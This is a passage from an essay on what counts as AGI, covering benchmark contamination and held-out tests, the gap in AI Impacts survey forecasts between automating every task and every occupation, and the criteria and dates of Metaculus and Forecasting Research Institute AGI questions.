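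Disagreement between judges doesn't make the reward random. Suppose half the critics love bare white canvases and hate crowded historical scenes, and the other half feel the opposite. Both kinds of picture get the same average rating, so a model given only the averages can't learn anything from them. If the model is also told which critic gave each rating, the ratings become consistent and it can learn to please either group.

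A machine can reach human level in art even if critics disagree about what is good, because human artists face the same divided critics. If critics compare the machine's pictures with people's without knowing which is which, and prefer the machine's half the time, it has matched the artists. Bachman's own reasons also don't justify "never". He says that a top grade for writing will be very hard to reach "with current training paradigms", and a new method could change that.

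Epoch's results suggest that agreement on standards isn't enough to make a task easy. Bachman counts design among the subjects with well-established principles. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, but the model produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer given the same task made a clean one. Hong and colleagues could see which was better, but the model hadn't learned the standard from the examples. Von Neumann raised the same difficulty with triangles, which people can recognise without being able to say exactly what they are recognising.

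### Fixed samples and unsolved problems

Landgrebe and Smith make a broader objection to test results in their October 2026 paper. They cite research showing that commercial models could fill in a wrong answer that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question. Nobody could work out that exact answer from the question alone, so the models had probably seen the test before. Landgrebe and Smith also invoke Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They argue that even a test that hasn't leaked is "a fixed sample from a fixed distribution". A high score therefore can't show that a model will cope when circumstances change, an ability they think intelligence requires.

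Landgrebe and Smith compare SWE-bench Verified, on which leading models scored above 70 per cent, with SWE-bench Pro, which its makers designed to prevent answers from leaking. Comparable models scored only about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro when it was released. But Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from leaked answers.

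One way to test the objection is to use questions the model can't have seen. LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, keeps adding new ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on its panel expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on problems from the third quarter of 2025. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20 to 45 per cent, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 still led with 53 points, but the older Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close behind with 50 and 47.

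ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of the objection because each game has different rules and the foundation keeps the games used for official scores private, so a model can't recall their solutions from training. Scores on these hidden games rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training.

Problems that nobody has solved provide stronger evidence, since there is no answer to leak. Leaks can't be fully ruled out for FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for it and has had access to many of the problems. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the announcement when discussing mathematicians' fears for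 their profession. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic claims Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

OpenAI itself says that the manuscripts without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Even a checked proof establishes only the statement someone typed in, so people still have to confirm that it is the one they meant. This check matters for the most dramatic claim so far, a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers). Mowshowitz mentions the claim in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* but had not yet examined it.

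Companies also choose which successes to announce. If a model solves 700 problems, it matters whether it tried 1,000 or a million. A fixed list of unsolved problems avoids this, because everyone can see which ones remain. Epoch AI keeps one called FrontierMath: Open Problems. It discusses the idea in its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, which also covers whether a benchmark for AGI is possible.

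These results refute the claim that high scores only reflect familiar questions. They don't show that models can handle every kind of change, since proving a new theorem is still the same kind of task, and a game has fixed rules. Landgrebe and Smith could cite the freelance projects and Epoch's tasks, where models do worse and conditions are closer to the open-ended ones they have in mind. But scores on the freelance projects were rising quickly up to July 2026, and their argument gives no basis for predicting where the rise should stop. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed benchmarks are not evidence that machines can't have general intelligence.

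### Every task or every occupation

Forecasters, like critics and enthusiasts, often mean different things by AGI. Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has asked researchers at leading AI conferences when machines will match people. It asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks the others about full automation of labour, which means that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

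The table shows the date by which respondents as a group gave each event a 50 per cent chance of having happened. The figures for 2016 come partly from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and those for 2023 from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The latest survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the survey's figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

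| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The definitions imply that high-level machine intelligence is a stricter standard than full automation of labour. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, and the definitions can't explain why it is forecast 56 years later.

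The 2017 paper on the first survey called the two questions logically similar, and in the latest survey the researchers still say it isn't clear why the answers differ so much. Adoption doesn't obviously explain the gap, because both questions ask what machines could do, not when employers will use them. The wording may contribute, since "every task" may suggest a list of separate exercises like those in benchmarks, while an occupation suggests a whole working day, such as a surgeon's. People who got the second question also had to give dates for particular occupations first, which may have drawn their attention to the difficulties.

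*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a survey of the American public. It found that 39 per cent of adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 per cent of workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then. These answers fit the idea that people give later dates when they picture a job they know well. They are also consistent with each other, since a machine could make a great discovery and still be unable to run a nursery.

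AI Impacts also asks each question in two forms. Some respondents give the year by which the milestone has a 50 per cent chance of being reached, and others give the chance of reaching it within a fixed number of years. Consistent respondents would express the same beliefs either way, but the second form has tended to produce later dates. This can't explain the difference in the table, because the survey uses both forms for both questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, though with only moderate confidence that this is an improvement. A combined figure would be less likely to mislead someone who reads only one date, but it would also hide the difference between the two sets of answers, which is the most puzzling result in the surveys.

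Forecast dates also change when the definition stays the same. Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the date for AI to do every task moved 19 years earlier. Respondents to the 2024 survey answered before any of the results from 2025 and 2026. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it drew on.

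### What the forecasting questions require

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has two well-known questions about AGI. Both require a single system to pass every one of several tests. For "weakly general AI", the system must:

- pass a text-only Turing test of the type set for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former annual competition
- score at least 90 per cent on a test of what words like "they" refer to, similar to Lenat's sentence about the police
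- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

For the "first general AI system", it must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert questioning, pictures and sound are allowed and the judges try hard to expose it
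- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using robotic parts
- average at least 90 per cent on a wide range of exam questions, with no subject below 75 per cent
- solve at least 90 per cent of a set of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, at the first attempt

In late July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second, which requires a robot and a much harder Turing test. Similar numbers of people on the same website had answered each question, so the difference in definitions probably explains much of the four-year gap.

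The Turing tests in the Metaculus questions require a machine to seem human, though many readers take the questions to be about ability. A machine that could do every office job would still not count as AGI on Metaculus if its speed or knowledge revealed that it wasn't human. Companies have little commercial reason to train a model to hide these differences. Jones and Bergen's five-minute games don't settle the second question, which requires a two-hour test with determined judges. The forecasts therefore depend partly on when someone will build a good enough imitation of a person and organise a suitable test.

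The Forecasting Research Institute sets a demanding task standard for AGI, which must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

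Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes them earlier than they would otherwise be. A forecaster who gave exactly the median answers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. That chance would reach 50 per cent only when the conditional forecast reached 62.5 per cent, some time after 2050. The AI Impacts dates don't depend on this condition, so they are not directly comparable with the 2050 date.

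Under a looser definition, some researchers say AGI already exists. The magazine Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, as Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3 per cent said such a system already exists, and only 3.9 per cent, or four people, said nobody could ever build one. "A wide range" is far easier to satisfy than "every occupation". But the poll was small and surveyed different people from the institute's panel, so the definition may explain only part of the difference between "already" and 2050.

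People who share a definition can still give very different forecasts. The institute also asked when a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time, by METR's measure, at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Since all three groups answered the same question, the nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public must come from differences in their beliefs about progress or their knowledge of the subject.

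The answers a survey offers also matter. The same institute asked its panel to choose among three descriptions of AI in 2030, for slow, moderate and rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) criticised this framing in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Someone who expects rapid progress in mathematics but slow progress in office work has no accurate option, and after the results of 2026 that expectation is reasonable.
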